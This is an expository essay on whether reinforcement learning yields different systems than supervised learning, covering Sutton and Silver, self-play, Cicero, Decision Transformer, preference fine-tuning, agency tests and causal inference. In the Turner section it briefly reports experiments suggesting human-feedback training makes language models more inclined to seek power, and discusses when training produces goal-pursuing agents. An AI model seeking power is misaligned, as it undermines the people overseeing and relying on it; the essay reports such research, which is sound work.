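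Sutton and Javed's position in the 2026 interview is also milder than it sounded a year earlier. Sutton had told Patel that a language model can't even serve as a starting point for learning from experience, because prior knowledge has to be about some truth and the model has none. Javed now said that they don't mind any amount of pre-training, and that the big disagreement is over stopping learning afterwards. But he didn't think engineers could just switch learning back on in an existing model. He said they would have to train a new one with algorithms that also learn how to learn, or the model would lose old knowledge as it learned new things.

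### Rewards that come from the world

Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from long streams of experience, perhaps lasting years, instead of by imitation. Today's chatbots, by contrast, have short conversations and retain nothing from them. The agents would interact with the world through sensors, software and machines as well as dialogue. They would plan by predicting the effects of their actions, and their rewards would come from those effects.

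The argument rests mostly on the last of these. Developers often train language models on experts' ratings of their answers. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement, because the expert scores an answer before anyone has acted on it. With a cake recipe, the expert judges whether it looks good, while a grounded reward would come from someone who baked the cake and ate it. If the expert wrongly thinks that a pinch of some odd spice would ruin the cake, a system trained on the ratings learns to avoid the spice permanently, whereas one trained on the eaters' verdicts could discover that it helps. Both rewards come from human opinion, but they differ in whether people form that opinion before or after the consequences.

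This is a good argument about ability, because a system trained to please a judge is unlikely to find what the judge undervalues. The main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves theorems in a formal language. It generated a hundred million proofs by RL, using a proof checker to identify which ones worked, though it started from about a hundred thousand human proofs.

Silver and Sutton argue that a system trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem by spirits, while one trained on the thought of 300 years ago would use Newton's mechanics. People got past each stage by making hypotheses and running experiments. Without such contact with the world, they say, an agent becomes an "echo chamber" of what humans already believe. The history is fair, but it shows only that somebody has to run the experiments, not that the learner does. A student who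 reads the results of an experiment can give up a false belief as thoroughly as the person who ran it.

Sutton's more recent statements also rely less on the training method to distinguish systems. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports a speech in which he described discovery as producing variations, evaluating them and keeping the good ones. He said ordinary generative AI lacks the evaluation step. But his list of systems capable of true discovery included AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and the coding assistant Claude Code. DeepMind trained AlphaFold mainly by supervised learning, on protein structures that laboratories had already worked out. If AlphaFold belongs on the list, discovery requires some check on a system's results, and RL is one way to provide it.

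### Bringing about any outcome

Sergey Levine, a robotics researcher at Berkeley, argues in *Understanding the World Through Action* (2021) that a system able to control its surroundings in many different ways must understand what causes what.

A drawer might have three levers, one that opens it, one that shuts it and one that locks it. An agent rewarded only for opening the drawer needs to learn about only one lever. An agent trained on every outcome learns a policy $\pi(a|s,g)$, which chooses an action $a$ given the state $s$ and a requested goal $g$. To succeed, it must learn which lever produces each outcome. Anyone could then work out what the levers do by requesting each outcome and watching which lever the agent pulls. In that sense, a policy that can reach any goal contains a world model, even if nobody trained it to predict anything.

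Causes matter here because an agent that relies only on correlations can choose actions that don't work. A falling barometer predicts rain very well, so a supervised model can use it to forecast the weather. But an agent that tries to bring rain by turning the needle will learn from experience that this has no effect on the weather.

The argument depends on agents having a variety of goals, which standard RL doesn't provide. As Levine acknowledges, a person usually specifies one reward by hand, and the agent learns whatever behaviour earns it. An agent with one narrow goal may succeed by using shortcuts. Levine also admits that methods for reaching arbitrary goals are often unstable, and that some tasks don't involve reaching a particular state. Keeping a crowd entertained for an hour would be an example.

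Levine's argument relies less on an agent's own experience than Sutton's does. He imagines a robot that practises in its spare time, then adds that it could practise in memory, using offline RL on records of past work. The source of those records makes little difference to how the algorithm works. So for Levine, an agent comes to understand causes by having to work out how to produce outcomes. It could in principle do this with another system's data, if there were a way around offline RL's usual difficulty with untried actions.

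### What an opponent adds

Unlike the physical world, an opponent looks for an agent's weaknesses. A network that has learned chess only from masters' games has the same problem as the steering network once the car's wheels are off the road. Masters rarely leave a queen where a pawn can take it, so their games contain few examples of that mistake being punished. If the network makes the mistake, a competent opponent will respond to the move actually played and take the queen.

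The opponent also has to be about the right strength. If a learner wins a fraction $p$ of its games and there are no draws, the result of one game carries on average

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. When $p$ is one half, this comes to 1 bit. A beginner who loses 99 games in 100 to a grandmaster gets about 0.08 bits per game from the results, roughly a twelfth as much. In self-play, the opponent is a copy of the learner, so $p$ stays near one half however strong they both become. The exercises get harder exactly as fast as the pupil improves, and nobody has to write them. Silver and Sutton credit self-play with matching or beating human performance in backgammon, Go, chess, poker and Stratego.

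As an argument about ability, this is about as strong as the case for experience gets, and it also offers some support for the claim about understanding. A policy that has survived millions of attempts to beat it probably doesn't owe its success to a habit that its opponents happened to share with the people who produced a dataset. But in self-play the opponent is a copy of the learner and has the same blind spots. If neither ever considers a certain attack, self-play may never expose the weakness.

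### Going round in circles

Self-play can also fail while its measured results look good. Suppose a learner plays rock-paper-scissors and trains only against its latest version. If that version always plays rock, the learner switches to paper. It then learns scissors to beat paper, and rock to beat scissors. Each version beats the previous one every time, but after three rounds of training the learner is back where it started.

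The fix is to train against the whole history of play. In 1951 the mathematician George Brown proposed fictitious play, in which a player always chooses the best answer to the average of everything the opponent has played so far. The table shows what happens if a learner does this against its own past moves, starting from rock and switching whenever a new move would do as well as the current one. A win counts 1 and a loss −1.

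| Rounds so far | Rock, paper, scissors played | Most that any reply could gain per game against this mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 0 | 1/3 |
| 6 | 1, 2, 3 | 1/6 |
| 9 | 4, 2, 3 | 1/9 |
| 99 | 34, 32, 33 | 1/99 |

The newest version still plays a single move and loses to whichever move beats it. But the mixture of all versions approaches playing each move one third of the time, which no opponent can beat on average. Julia Robinson proved, also in 1951, that these mixtures approach an unbeatable strategy in every two-player game with finitely many strategies where one side's gain is the other's loss. So the mixture is the strategy to keep at the end of training.

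How much this matters depends on the game. In 2020 Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind compared real games to spinning tops, where height represents skill and width represents the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles among players of equal skill. Cycles are most common at intermediate skill levels, where a learner can get stuck if it trains against too few opponents. The video game StarCraft II has many such cycles, so DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar trained in a league that kept old versions as opponents. The league also included "exploiters", which were trained only to find weaknesses in the main players. AlphaStar learned its first policy by imitating human games.

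### Playing with people

Robinson's guarantee covers two players with opposed interests. With more players, or when players can gain by cooperating, there may be many stable ways to play, and nothing in self-play favors the one that people use. For example, if two cars get a reward for not colliding, self-play will teach them both to keep left or both to keep right. Either convention works perfectly among copies of the same car, but a car that learned to keep left would be dangerous in Paris, where people drive on the right.

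Researchers at Meta ran into this problem with the board game Diplomacy. Seven players command the powers of Europe before the First World War, writing their orders in secret and revealing them together. All units are equally strong, so an attack usually needs support, often from another player's units. Players normally negotiate before each turn, but in the "no-press" version they can't talk and still have to guess who will help whom.

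In 2021 Anton Bakhtin, David Wu and colleagues published *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, which describes DORA, an agent that learned without any human games. DORA reached superhuman strength in a two-player version, as the theory suggested it might. In the seven-player game, it learned to play in a way that was incompatible with agents whose training began from human games. Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that self-play alone may not be enough for superhuman Diplomacy.

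The group's remedy was to keep self-play close to human habits. First they trained a network to imitate human players, which gives each action $a$ a probability $\tau(a)$. Then the agent looked for a policy that scores well without straying too far from the imitation:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a)\;-\;\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\tau),\qquad \pi(a)\propto \tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the expected score after action $a$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy is from the human one. The expression on the right gives the solution when the $Q$ values are fixed. The number $\lambda$ sets how strongly the agent is penalised for differing from the human policy. Suppose people choose a customary move 90 per cent of the time and an unusual one 10 per cent, with expected scores of 0.4 and 0.5 respectively. With $\lambda=0.1$, the agent plays the unusual move about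 23 per cent of the time. With $\lambda=0.01$, it almost always plays the unusual move.

In 2022, an agent called Diplodocus, built on this method, entered a 200-game no-press tournament with 62 human players. Two versions of it finished with higher average scores than everyone else who played more than two games. Cicero, published later that year, added negotiation. It combined this kind of planning with a language model trained on messages from human games, and used the plans to decide what to say. Over 40 games in an online league, it scored more than double the human average and ranked in the top tenth of those who had played more than once.

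So Cicero got something from human examples that a great deal of play against copies of itself hadn't supplied. Sutton could fairly reply that playing against copies is the wrong experience, and he would probably be right that an agent would learn people's conventions from the consequences if it played enough games with them. But people play slowly and won't play millions of games with a beginner, and the records of their past games already contain much of what the agent needs to know.

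### Two companies built on the argument

Silver and his coauthor have both founded companies to act on their essay. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is based in London and raised $1.1 billion in April 2026. Kahn reports that it is committed to reaching superintelligence through RL (*Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders,' hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, 2026). Three of the six new cofounders worked on AlphaStar, including Czarnecki, who will oversee the science team. In June, the company and Google Cloud announced that Google would supply Ineffable's computing infrastructure (*Ineffable Intelligence Selects Google Cloud To Power Its Superintelligence Mission*, 2026).

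It has said much less about its results. FutureSearch's *How Long Will David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence Stay Dark?*, a forecaster's post from the summer of 2026, found no papers, benchmarks or demonstrations and gave February 2028 as the median date for a first public result, most likely in games or simulated environments. When Kahn reported the hires in September, the company confirmed them and declined to say more.

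After leaving John Carmack's company Keen Technologies, Sutton and Javed launched Oak Lab in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack to build his own AI*. They want to build an agent that keeps learning in real time on about 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses. The plan goes back to *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of a talk Sutton gave in 2025. It describes an RL agent that learns a world model, keeps all its parts learning and continually forms new abstractions. Every weight has its own learning rate, which the agent also learns, so that a few weights can change quickly while most of what it knows stays the same.

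One component, continual backprop, already has published research behind it. Sutton and colleagues described it in *Nature* before the company existed. It keeps adding fresh random units to a network so that the network doesn't lose its ability to learn. The rest is mostly a research plan. Javed told Sequoia Capital that running a trillion-parameter agent on 20 watts is impossible with current technology but may be possible in five to ten years, and that performance will almost certainly get worse before it gets better. In the same interview, Sutton said that the field has no example of a system that learns a model of its world and then plans with it. That is too strong if taken literally, since R-Max does this on a small scale. Javed narrowed the claim to models built from abstractions that the system discovered for itself. Sutton's claim is still striking because he thinks language models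 lack a learned model of consequences.

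## The argument that the two kinds of training do not make two kinds of system

Sutton's complaint about language models is about what a trained network contains, which we can't learn from the name of its training method. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who wrote his doctoral thesis on RL theory, makes a similar point about the word "agent". RL researchers already called their systems agents in 1995, long before today's large neural networks. The term did not come from comparing training methods and finding RL especially likely to produce planning. As a student, Turner believed that RL makes agents and supervised learning doesn't, and he now thinks the field's vocabulary encouraged this belief.

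Turner recommends calling a trained network a policy, which implies only that it maps observations to outputs. A policy might plan towards a goal or be a large collection of reactions to particular situations, and researchers have to examine it to find out which. Turner compares calling it an agent before they have done so to a detective calling one of the suspects the criminal.

### Reasons to think that RL produces agents

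Turner accepts that the word "agent" might still turn out to fit. RL often works for video games and robots, where success seems to require independent action, and he counts this as weak evidence that the word fits. Another possible reason is that RL can teach behaviour nobody can demonstrate, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. Turner replies that if someone could demonstrate the backflip, supervised learning could teach it too, so RL may only provide a training signal in more situations.

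In many RL algorithms, the policy's behaviour affects its later training data. Turner suggests that this could favour policies whose actions build on one another over time, which is close to Butlin's condition for agency. But he calls his thoughts on this vague and gives the point little weight. He also mentions experiments suggesting that training on human feedback makes language models more inclined to seek power, though he had only skimmed them.

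Turner rates the evidence from biology most highly. Human and animal brains seem to use something like RL, and people sometimes pursue goals. However, brains probably learn in other ways too, so this doesn't show that RL is what leads people to pursue goals. Turner leans towards the view that RL makes a network combine its abilities from pre-training to pursue goals. He doesn't consider the case conclusive, and he warns that a network with only pre-training might pursue goals as well.

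In a companion essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argues that a system trained by RL need not care about reward even if it pursues a goal. Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, and each press strengthens the computations that led there, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The robot may later work out what the button does, but its training has strengthened the computations for dealing with rubbish, not for pressing buttons. Turner adds that the loss in supervised learning also reshapes a network without necessarily becoming its goal. Butlin could accept this, because by a system's goal he means a function that training gave it, not an aim it has in mind.

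### Distant rewards

The best reply to Turner concerns distant rewards. *Instrumentality makes agents agenty*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, considers a game that takes thousands of moves to produce any reward. Almost everything a successful policy does in that game has to be an intermediate step. Training doesn't grade these steps separately, so it leaves room for many internal strategies, including representing a goal and working towards it.

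Pre-training scores a language model on each token it predicts. The model can't use one prediction to make later ones easier, because the rest of the text is already fixed. If it developed a tendency to pursue something other than accurate prediction, its predictions would usually get worse and training would correct the tendency.

This is a plausible reason to expect more goal pursuit from RL, but it depends on delayed and infrequent feedback. A bandit problem uses reward but has no delay. In other tasks, engineers can shorten the delay. Instead of rewarding a walking robot only for reaching the end of a track, they can reward it at each moment for moving forward or for matching a demonstrator's movements. *Implied utilities of simulators are broad dense and shallow* describes the limiting case, in which the reward grades every possible output and RL produces updates similar to those of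 prediction. Engineers can also lengthen the delay for a language model by having a critic score a long passage and crediting the early tokens with that score, which gives those tokens instrumental value. Both posts conclude that there is no deep difference in kind.

### The same update with a different weight

The mathematics of the updates supports them. Suppose a network chooses among three actions by giving each a score $z_a$, called a logit, which a standard formula turns into a probability:

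$$p_a=\frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

The probabilities are currently 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If a supervised example gives action 2 as correct, training moves the logits in the direction that raises $\log p_2$ fastest. This is the correct answer minus the current probabilities:

$$(0,1,0)-(0.5,0.3,0.2)=(-0.5,\;0.7,\;-0.2)$$

With a learning rate of 0.1, the probability of action 2 rises from 0.30 to about 0.32.

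In REINFORCE, a basic RL algorithm of the type called policy gradient, the network picks an action at random according to its own probabilities. If it picks action 2 and then receives a return of $G$, the update is

$$G\times(-0.5,\;0.7,\;-0.2)$$

If the return is 1, this update is exactly the supervised update. A return of 5 makes it five times as large, and a return of −1 reverses it. The two methods differ in who chose the action and in how the update is weighted.

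These differences matter over many updates. If every action has a return of 1, the updates for the three actions cancel out on average, so the network learns nothing from its own choices. If action 2 has a return of 1 and the others have 0, the average update is $(-0.15, 0.21, -0.06)$. This points in the same direction as the supervised update but is 30 per cent as large, because the network tries action 2 30 per cent of the time. If it tried action 2 once in a million attempts, it would learn extremely slowly, while a supervised learner could learn from the first example.

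If engineers set the reward for action 2 to 1 divided by its current probability, the average update equals the supervised one. *Instrumentality makes agents agenty* proposes training a predictor by RL to end up with an equivalent model, though much less efficiently, and this reward is one way to do that.

Butlin can accept all of this. In a long episode, $G$ includes rewards that arrive many steps later, so the weight carries the information about consequences that his definition requires.

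### Supervised learning on better data

Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta (2020), in *Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data*, develop this similarity into a general way of describing RL. They start from the expected return $J(\pi)$ and show that, if returns are positive, its logarithm can't be lower than

$$\sum_\tau q(\tau)\log G(\tau)\;-\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p_\pi)$$

Here $q$ is a set of weights on possible runs, which we can think of as a dataset, and the second term measures how far this dataset is from what the policy would produce. An algorithm can raise this quantity by alternating between two steps. It improves the data by giving more weight to runs with high returns, then improves the policy by imitating the data, which is exactly supervised learning.

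Suppose a policy produces two runs equally often, with returns of 3 and 1. Weighted by return, the first run makes up 75 per cent of the data, so a policy that imitates this data produces that run 75 per cent of the time. A second round of weighting and imitation raises this to 90 per cent, and a third to about 96 per cent. Over the three rounds, the expected return rises from 2 to 2.5, 2.8 and 2.93.

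But reweighting can't produce a run that the policy never takes. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that getting good data is the hard part, and they leave open how the algorithm should explore to find it. On their description, then, RL and supervised learning differ in the data. That difference is still important, because in ordinary supervised learning someone else has already collected good data.

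### Labels from a search

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, is an RL system whose network learns entirely from targets. The network takes a position and outputs a probability $p_a$ for each move and an estimate $v$ of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Before each move, the program uses the rules of the game to explore possible continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly and moves it has explored little. The number of visits to each move gives new probabilities, $\hat p_a$, from which the program chooses its move. When the game ends, it records the result $z$.

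Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, train the network to minimise

$$l=(z-v)^2-\sum_a \hat p_a\log p_a+c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared error in predicting the result. The second, called cross-entropy, is lowest when the network's move probabilities match those from the search. The third penalizes large weights $\theta$.

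If the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the search gives them 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the second term moves the logits along $(-0.3, 0.4, -0.1)$. This is the same calculation as in the supervised case, with the search probabilities as the label. If the network predicted 0.1 and the program won, the first term is $0.9^2=0.81$. No part of the update multiplies a sampled action by its return.

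The feedback therefore specifies what each output should have been, as in supervised learning. *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, drew its training examples uniformly from its recent games, much as a classifier might draw its examples from a collection of photographs.

AlphaZero is an RL system because of how it gets its labels. Its search looks ahead, so the resulting move probabilities are usually better than the network's first guess. Once the network has learned to match them, the next search starts from a better guess. Game results keep the value estimates tied to winning and losing. As the network improves, the old labels become outdated and the program has to play more games. AlphaZero went from random play to a superhuman level by repeating this cycle. Nobody could identify the cycle from the loss formula alone, because the formula would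 be the same if the labels came from human experts.

### Asking for a high return

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) trains a network with the same architecture as GPT language models to predict actions in recorded runs, without search or value estimates. Each run is a sequence that gives, for every step, the total reward still to come, the state and the action. To use the network, an operator enters a starting state and a desired total reward. The network outputs an action that fits runs with that total, and the program subtracts each reward received from the amount still to come.

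In one example, the task is to find the shortest path through a network of points, with a reward of −1 at every step until the goal. The model is trained only on random walks, but when Chen and colleagues ask it for the highest possible return, it produces the shortest paths.

On simulated robot tasks where an expert scores 100, Decision Transformer averaged 74.7. Conservative Q-learning, a leading offline RL method at the time, averaged 63.9, and imitating all the recorded runs averaged 46.4. The Atari results were more mixed, with Decision Transformer scoring higher than conservative Q-learning on Breakout but much lower on Qbert (15 against 104). Chen and colleagues also tried imitating only the best-scoring recorded runs on the robot tasks, which often worked about as well as Decision Transformer. Much of Decision Transformer's success there may therefore come from picking out good runs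 and copying them.

The method has a serious weakness when luck affects the results. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, show that, with unlimited data, such a model learns to choose action $a$ with probability

$$\pi(a|s,g)=\beta(a|s)\,\frac{P(g|s,a)}{P(g|s)}$$

Here $\beta$ is the policy that produced the records and $g$ is the requested return. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.9, while another gives a reward of 1 with a probability of one in ten and otherwise gives nothing. Every recorded run with a return of 1 used the second action, so if the operator requests 1, the model always chooses that action and gets an average return of 0.1. Requesting 0.9 fixes this case, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues give another in which no requested return works.

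They prove that the method finds a nearly optimal policy if actions have almost predictable results, the records contain enough runs with the desired return, and the operator asks for the right return. Even when results are fully predictable, the records may have to be very large to contain enough suitable runs. In one of their examples, the number of runs required grows roughly as $10^{H/2}$, where $H$ is the number of steps, which is about ten billion runs for 20 steps.

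Q-learning avoids this problem because it can combine parts of different runs. Suppose one recorded run goes from A to B and then earns nothing, while another goes from C to B and earns 10. Q-learning can pass the value of 10 back through B to A. A model that conditions on whole returns has no example of a run from A that earned 10. Combining runs in this way is called *trajectory stitching*, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the inability to do it as the Decision Transformer's central limitation. Eysenbach et al. prove in *Imitating past Successes Can Be Very Suboptimal* that similar methods don't necessarily improve on the policy that produced their data, though a simple modification guarantees that they do.

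Supervised learning can produce a high-return policy from records of mediocre performance, but it doesn't automatically do everything RL algorithms do with the same data. Decision Transformer is hard to classify under Butlin's definition. It learns how actions relate to later rewards, but its training makes it better at predicting actions, and a high return is the target only when the operator specifies one.

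### Fine-tuning language models

Developers often adjust a language model after pre-training by showing people two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better. They can then train the model directly on these comparisons, a form of supervised learning. Or they can first train a reward model to predict people's preferences, then use RL to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask why the two-step method often works better, even though the reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it was trained on.

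They prove that, under ideal conditions, both procedures produce the same policy. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B in three comparisons out of four. In the usual model of such choices, the probability of preferring A depends on the difference between the rewards:

$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

This equals three quarters when $r_A-r_B=\log 3$. If RL then maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping the choice varied, the best policy makes A $e^{\log 3}=3$ times as likely as B, so it chooses A three quarters of the time. Training directly on the comparisons gives A the same probability. Swamy and colleagues prove the general result, assuming that both procedures optimise perfectly and that the reward models can represent exactly the same preferences as the policies.

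They then tested the two procedures on writing short summaries, keeping other conditions as equal as possible. Both procedures started from the same language model and used the same human comparisons and update rule. In the RL procedure, the model wrote 25 summaries for each prompt, and a reward model picked the best and worst to form a new comparison. When GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged the summaries, the RL version's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher across different amounts of data.

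Swamy and colleagues found little support for several explanations. For example, nearly tripling the training set by adding prompts made almost no difference, though it should have helped if extra examples alone made training easier. They prefer the explanation that judging a summary is easier than writing one. If so, a reward model can learn a fairly simple standard from limited data, and RL can then find a policy that does well by that standard, while direct training has to learn the more complicated policy straight from the comparisons.

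If this explanation is right, RL's advantage should shrink when writing a summary is about as easy as judging one. When the task was to write a two-word summary, which is hardly harder than judging one, the advantage fell to about one percentage point. It disappeared when summaries were scored by how many words matched a reference summary in the right order. To judge summaries this way, a model must be able to reproduce the reference summary, so judging is no easier than writing. These tests support the explanation, though they cover only one kind of task and fairly small models.

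The results count against the idea that a model learns something special just by training on its own outputs. However, the reward model here learns from a fixed set of comparisons. When a reward comes from a proof checker or an opponent, each new attempt can provide information that wasn't in the original data. The argument about lost information doesn't apply in those cases, so the results don't undermine Sutton's case for learning from the world.

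### Judging agency without the training method

Some accounts of agency don't depend on whether a system learned from rewards or from correct answers. In Daniel Dennett's view, we can explain any system by its physical workings or by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, an approach he calls the intentional stance. The intentional stance adds nothing useful for a falling stone, whose path we can predict better with Newton's laws, but it's often the best way to predict what a person will do.

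Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, apply this to the part of AlphaGo that proposes moves. Without any search, this network merely reacts to each position. A mechanical description would be a huge list of weights, whereas saying that it wants to win at Go is short and useful. They turn the idea into a calculation that compares how well two kinds of description predict a system's behaviour:

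$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}$$

Here $M_g$ is the probability of the observed behaviour under a mixture of possible agents, each pursuing a goal with occasional mistakes, and $M_d$ is its probability under a mixture of devices, which follow rules linking inputs to outputs. The formula gives the two kinds of description equal weight at the start.

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle moving through a simple maze with four coloured balloons. In the agent descriptions, the triangle heads for one of the balloons, while in the device descriptions it responds only to what is in front of it and to its last move.

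| The triangle's movement | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 200 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The triangle's clumsy route to the blue balloon counts as stronger evidence of agency than its perfect route to the magenta one, because simple reactions would rarely take it to the blue balloon's awkward position. The odds of agency also depend on which goals and rules the observer considers. An RL-trained system and its perfect supervised copy would always get the same odds, since the calculation uses only behaviour.

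Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that actual behaviour isn't enough to make something an agent. For example, a rock may happen to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. They propose that agents are systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. The rock isn't an agent by this definition, because it would stay the same if someone widened the pipe.

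Their main example is a mouse standing between two squares. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten, and because of ice the mouse ends up where it meant to go only three times in four. If it heads right, it gets the cheese with probability $0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=0.7$. If it heads left, the probability is 0.3. If the mouse learns that the cheese is now usually on the left, it will head left. It would also change direction if the ice started sending it the wrong way three times in four. But if its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, changes to the ice would not affect its choice. The test can therefore show that the mouse's position has only instrumental value.

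This test classifies frozen policies differently from Butlin's. If engineers reverse the joystick on an Atari game, a frozen network will keep making the same movements. It would learn different ones if retrained, so Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent but generally not the finished policy. They treat thermostats similarly. An existing thermostat won't adapt if its heater starts cooling the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known.

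But the test may not exclude supervised learning once we include the process that created a system. If engineers swap the labels for cats and dogs before training, they get a classifier with the opposite outputs. If we count the loss as an effect of those outputs, the training process has adapted to a change in their effects. Reversing a joystick doesn't change how an imitator is trained if the records of human play stay the same. But if the process includes the human player, it would produce new records and therefore a different imitator.

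Some frozen networks can also adapt. Suppose RL trains a network to choose between two levers, only one of which gives a reward, and the rewarded lever changes from time to time. If the network's input includes its recent choices and rewards, it can learn to switch levers after several failures, and it will still do so after engineers freeze its weights. A network trained by the same algorithm without that input will keep pulling the lever that used to give a reward.

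## Whether a system can learn to act from records of others acting

Sutton expects a system that learns only from records of others acting to lack something it could get only by acting itself. Those who attribute the difference between reinforcement learning agents and supervised models to their data expect good enough records to supply it too. A mathematical result about cause and effect seems at first to prove Sutton right.

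### Seeing and doing

A barometer's reading predicts rain, but turning the needle doesn't cause it. To mark this difference, statisticians write $P(Y\mid X)$ for the probability of $Y$ among cases where someone observed $X$, and $P(Y\mid do(X))$ for its probability if someone intervenes to make $X$ happen.

A drug can look helpful in records of who took it and still lower survival if everyone is given it. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes an imaginary drug whose takers survive more often than other patients by over 40 percentage points. Yet 25 per cent of patients would survive if officials gave it to everyone, and 40 per cent would survive if they gave it to no one. The drug looks good in the records because the doctors in the example are skilled at choosing the patients it helps.

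The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged causal questions in a hierarchy of three layers, which correspond to seeing, doing and imagining. An example of a first-layer question is what a symptom indicates about a disease. A second-layer question is whether a headache will go away if someone takes an aspirin. A third-layer question is whether a headache that went away after an aspirin would have gone away without it. Bareinboim and colleagues place supervised learning on the first layer and RL on the second.

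They also prove the causal hierarchy theorem, by which information from one layer almost never settles all the questions on the layer above. "Almost never" here means that if we drew a world's causal mechanisms at random from any smooth distribution, there would be zero probability that a lower layer settled everything above it.

In one of their examples, half the patients in a set of medical records received a treatment, and half of the treated and half of the untreated recovered. Perhaps the treatment does nothing. Or perhaps a quarter of all patients would recover only if treated, and none of them received the treatment. The records would look the same in both cases, but if everyone were treated, half would recover in the first case and three quarters in the second.

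Bareinboim and colleagues stress that causal inference is still possible under the theorem, but the learner needs some assumption besides the data, such as which variables can affect which. Much of their chapter is about what follows from such assumptions. The theorem also limits RL, because acting takes a learner only from the first layer to the second. In the drug example, only about 2 per cent of the untreated patients who died would have survived with treatment, but no experiment could establish this, because nobody can go back and treat them.

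### The hidden coin

Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin and shows it to an expert, who presses button 1 for heads or button 0 for tails. A correct press earns a reward of 1 and a wrong press earns nothing. The expert never makes a mistake, so every press of button 1 in the records earned the reward. A learner who can't see the coin and presses button 1 will earn it only half the time on average.

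$$P(\text{paid}\mid \text{press }1)=1,\qquad P(\text{paid}\mid do(\text{press }1))=\tfrac12\times 1+\tfrac12\times 0=\tfrac12$$

On the left, the expert made the press, so the coin must have shown heads. On the right, the learner made the press independently of the coin, so we have to average over both outcomes.

A million more records of the same expert would leave the left-hand figure at 1. Offline RL doesn't help either, because Q-learning on these records would give both buttons a value of 1. This is a problem for Levine's hope that offline RL can teach a system about causes. But a learner that presses the buttons itself will find after a few dozen tries that each gives a reward about half the time.

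A purely supervised learner would also learn how often button 1 pays if its records came from someone who pressed at random. Half the presses of button 1 in those records would be unpaid, so a network trained to predict the payment would predict one half. Supervised learning is therefore placed on the first layer because of the data it usually gets. It can learn about the second layer from the results of a randomised trial.

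### Taking one's own actions as evidence

If the learner plays the coin game only once, its mistake does no harm, because no strategy has a better than even chance of winning. The mistake matters when the same hidden fact affects a series of choices. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows this for models that learn to predict an expert's records and then act on their own predictions.

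When such a model generates an action, that action becomes part of its input, and the model treats it as if the expert had chosen it. In the coin game, the model might pick button 1 at random. In the records, the expert pressed 1 only when the coin showed heads, so the model infers heads and predicts payment with certainty. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

They demonstrate the effect with a bandit problem that has five levers. The best lever pays 75 per cent of the time and the others pay 25 per cent. The expert knows which is best but is careless, and pulls it only 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. Suppose the model pulls lever 3 and gets nothing. The odds that lever 3 is the best, rather than lever 1, then change by a factor of

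$$\frac{0.6}{0.1}\times\frac{0.25}{0.75}=6\times\frac13=2$$

The missing payment divides the odds that lever 3 is the best by three. But the model also multiplies those odds by six because of the pull itself, since an expert would have been six times as likely to pull lever 3 if it were the best. The odds therefore double, even though the lever didn't pay. The correct calculation leaves out the factor of six, because the model's own pull is an intervention and carries no information about the levers.

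In one sample run of twenty pulls, the model pulled lever 3 nineteen times, though that lever gave a reward only five times, and never tried lever 1, which was the best. In a second run, it mostly pulled a wrong lever. With the corrected calculation, it had settled on lever 1 by the end of each of the three runs.

Language models can make the same error, since each token they generate becomes input for the next. A person who writes that cheeseburgers are on the menu has usually seen the menu. If a model generates that sentence by chance, the most likely continuation is text by someone who has seen them there. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the rest of the input already shows what the writer knew. In the coin game, if the coin isn't flipped again, a single unrewarded press is enough to correct the model. A Decision Transformer asked for a high return can go wrong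 in a related way, since the request also acts as false evidence about the hidden fact.

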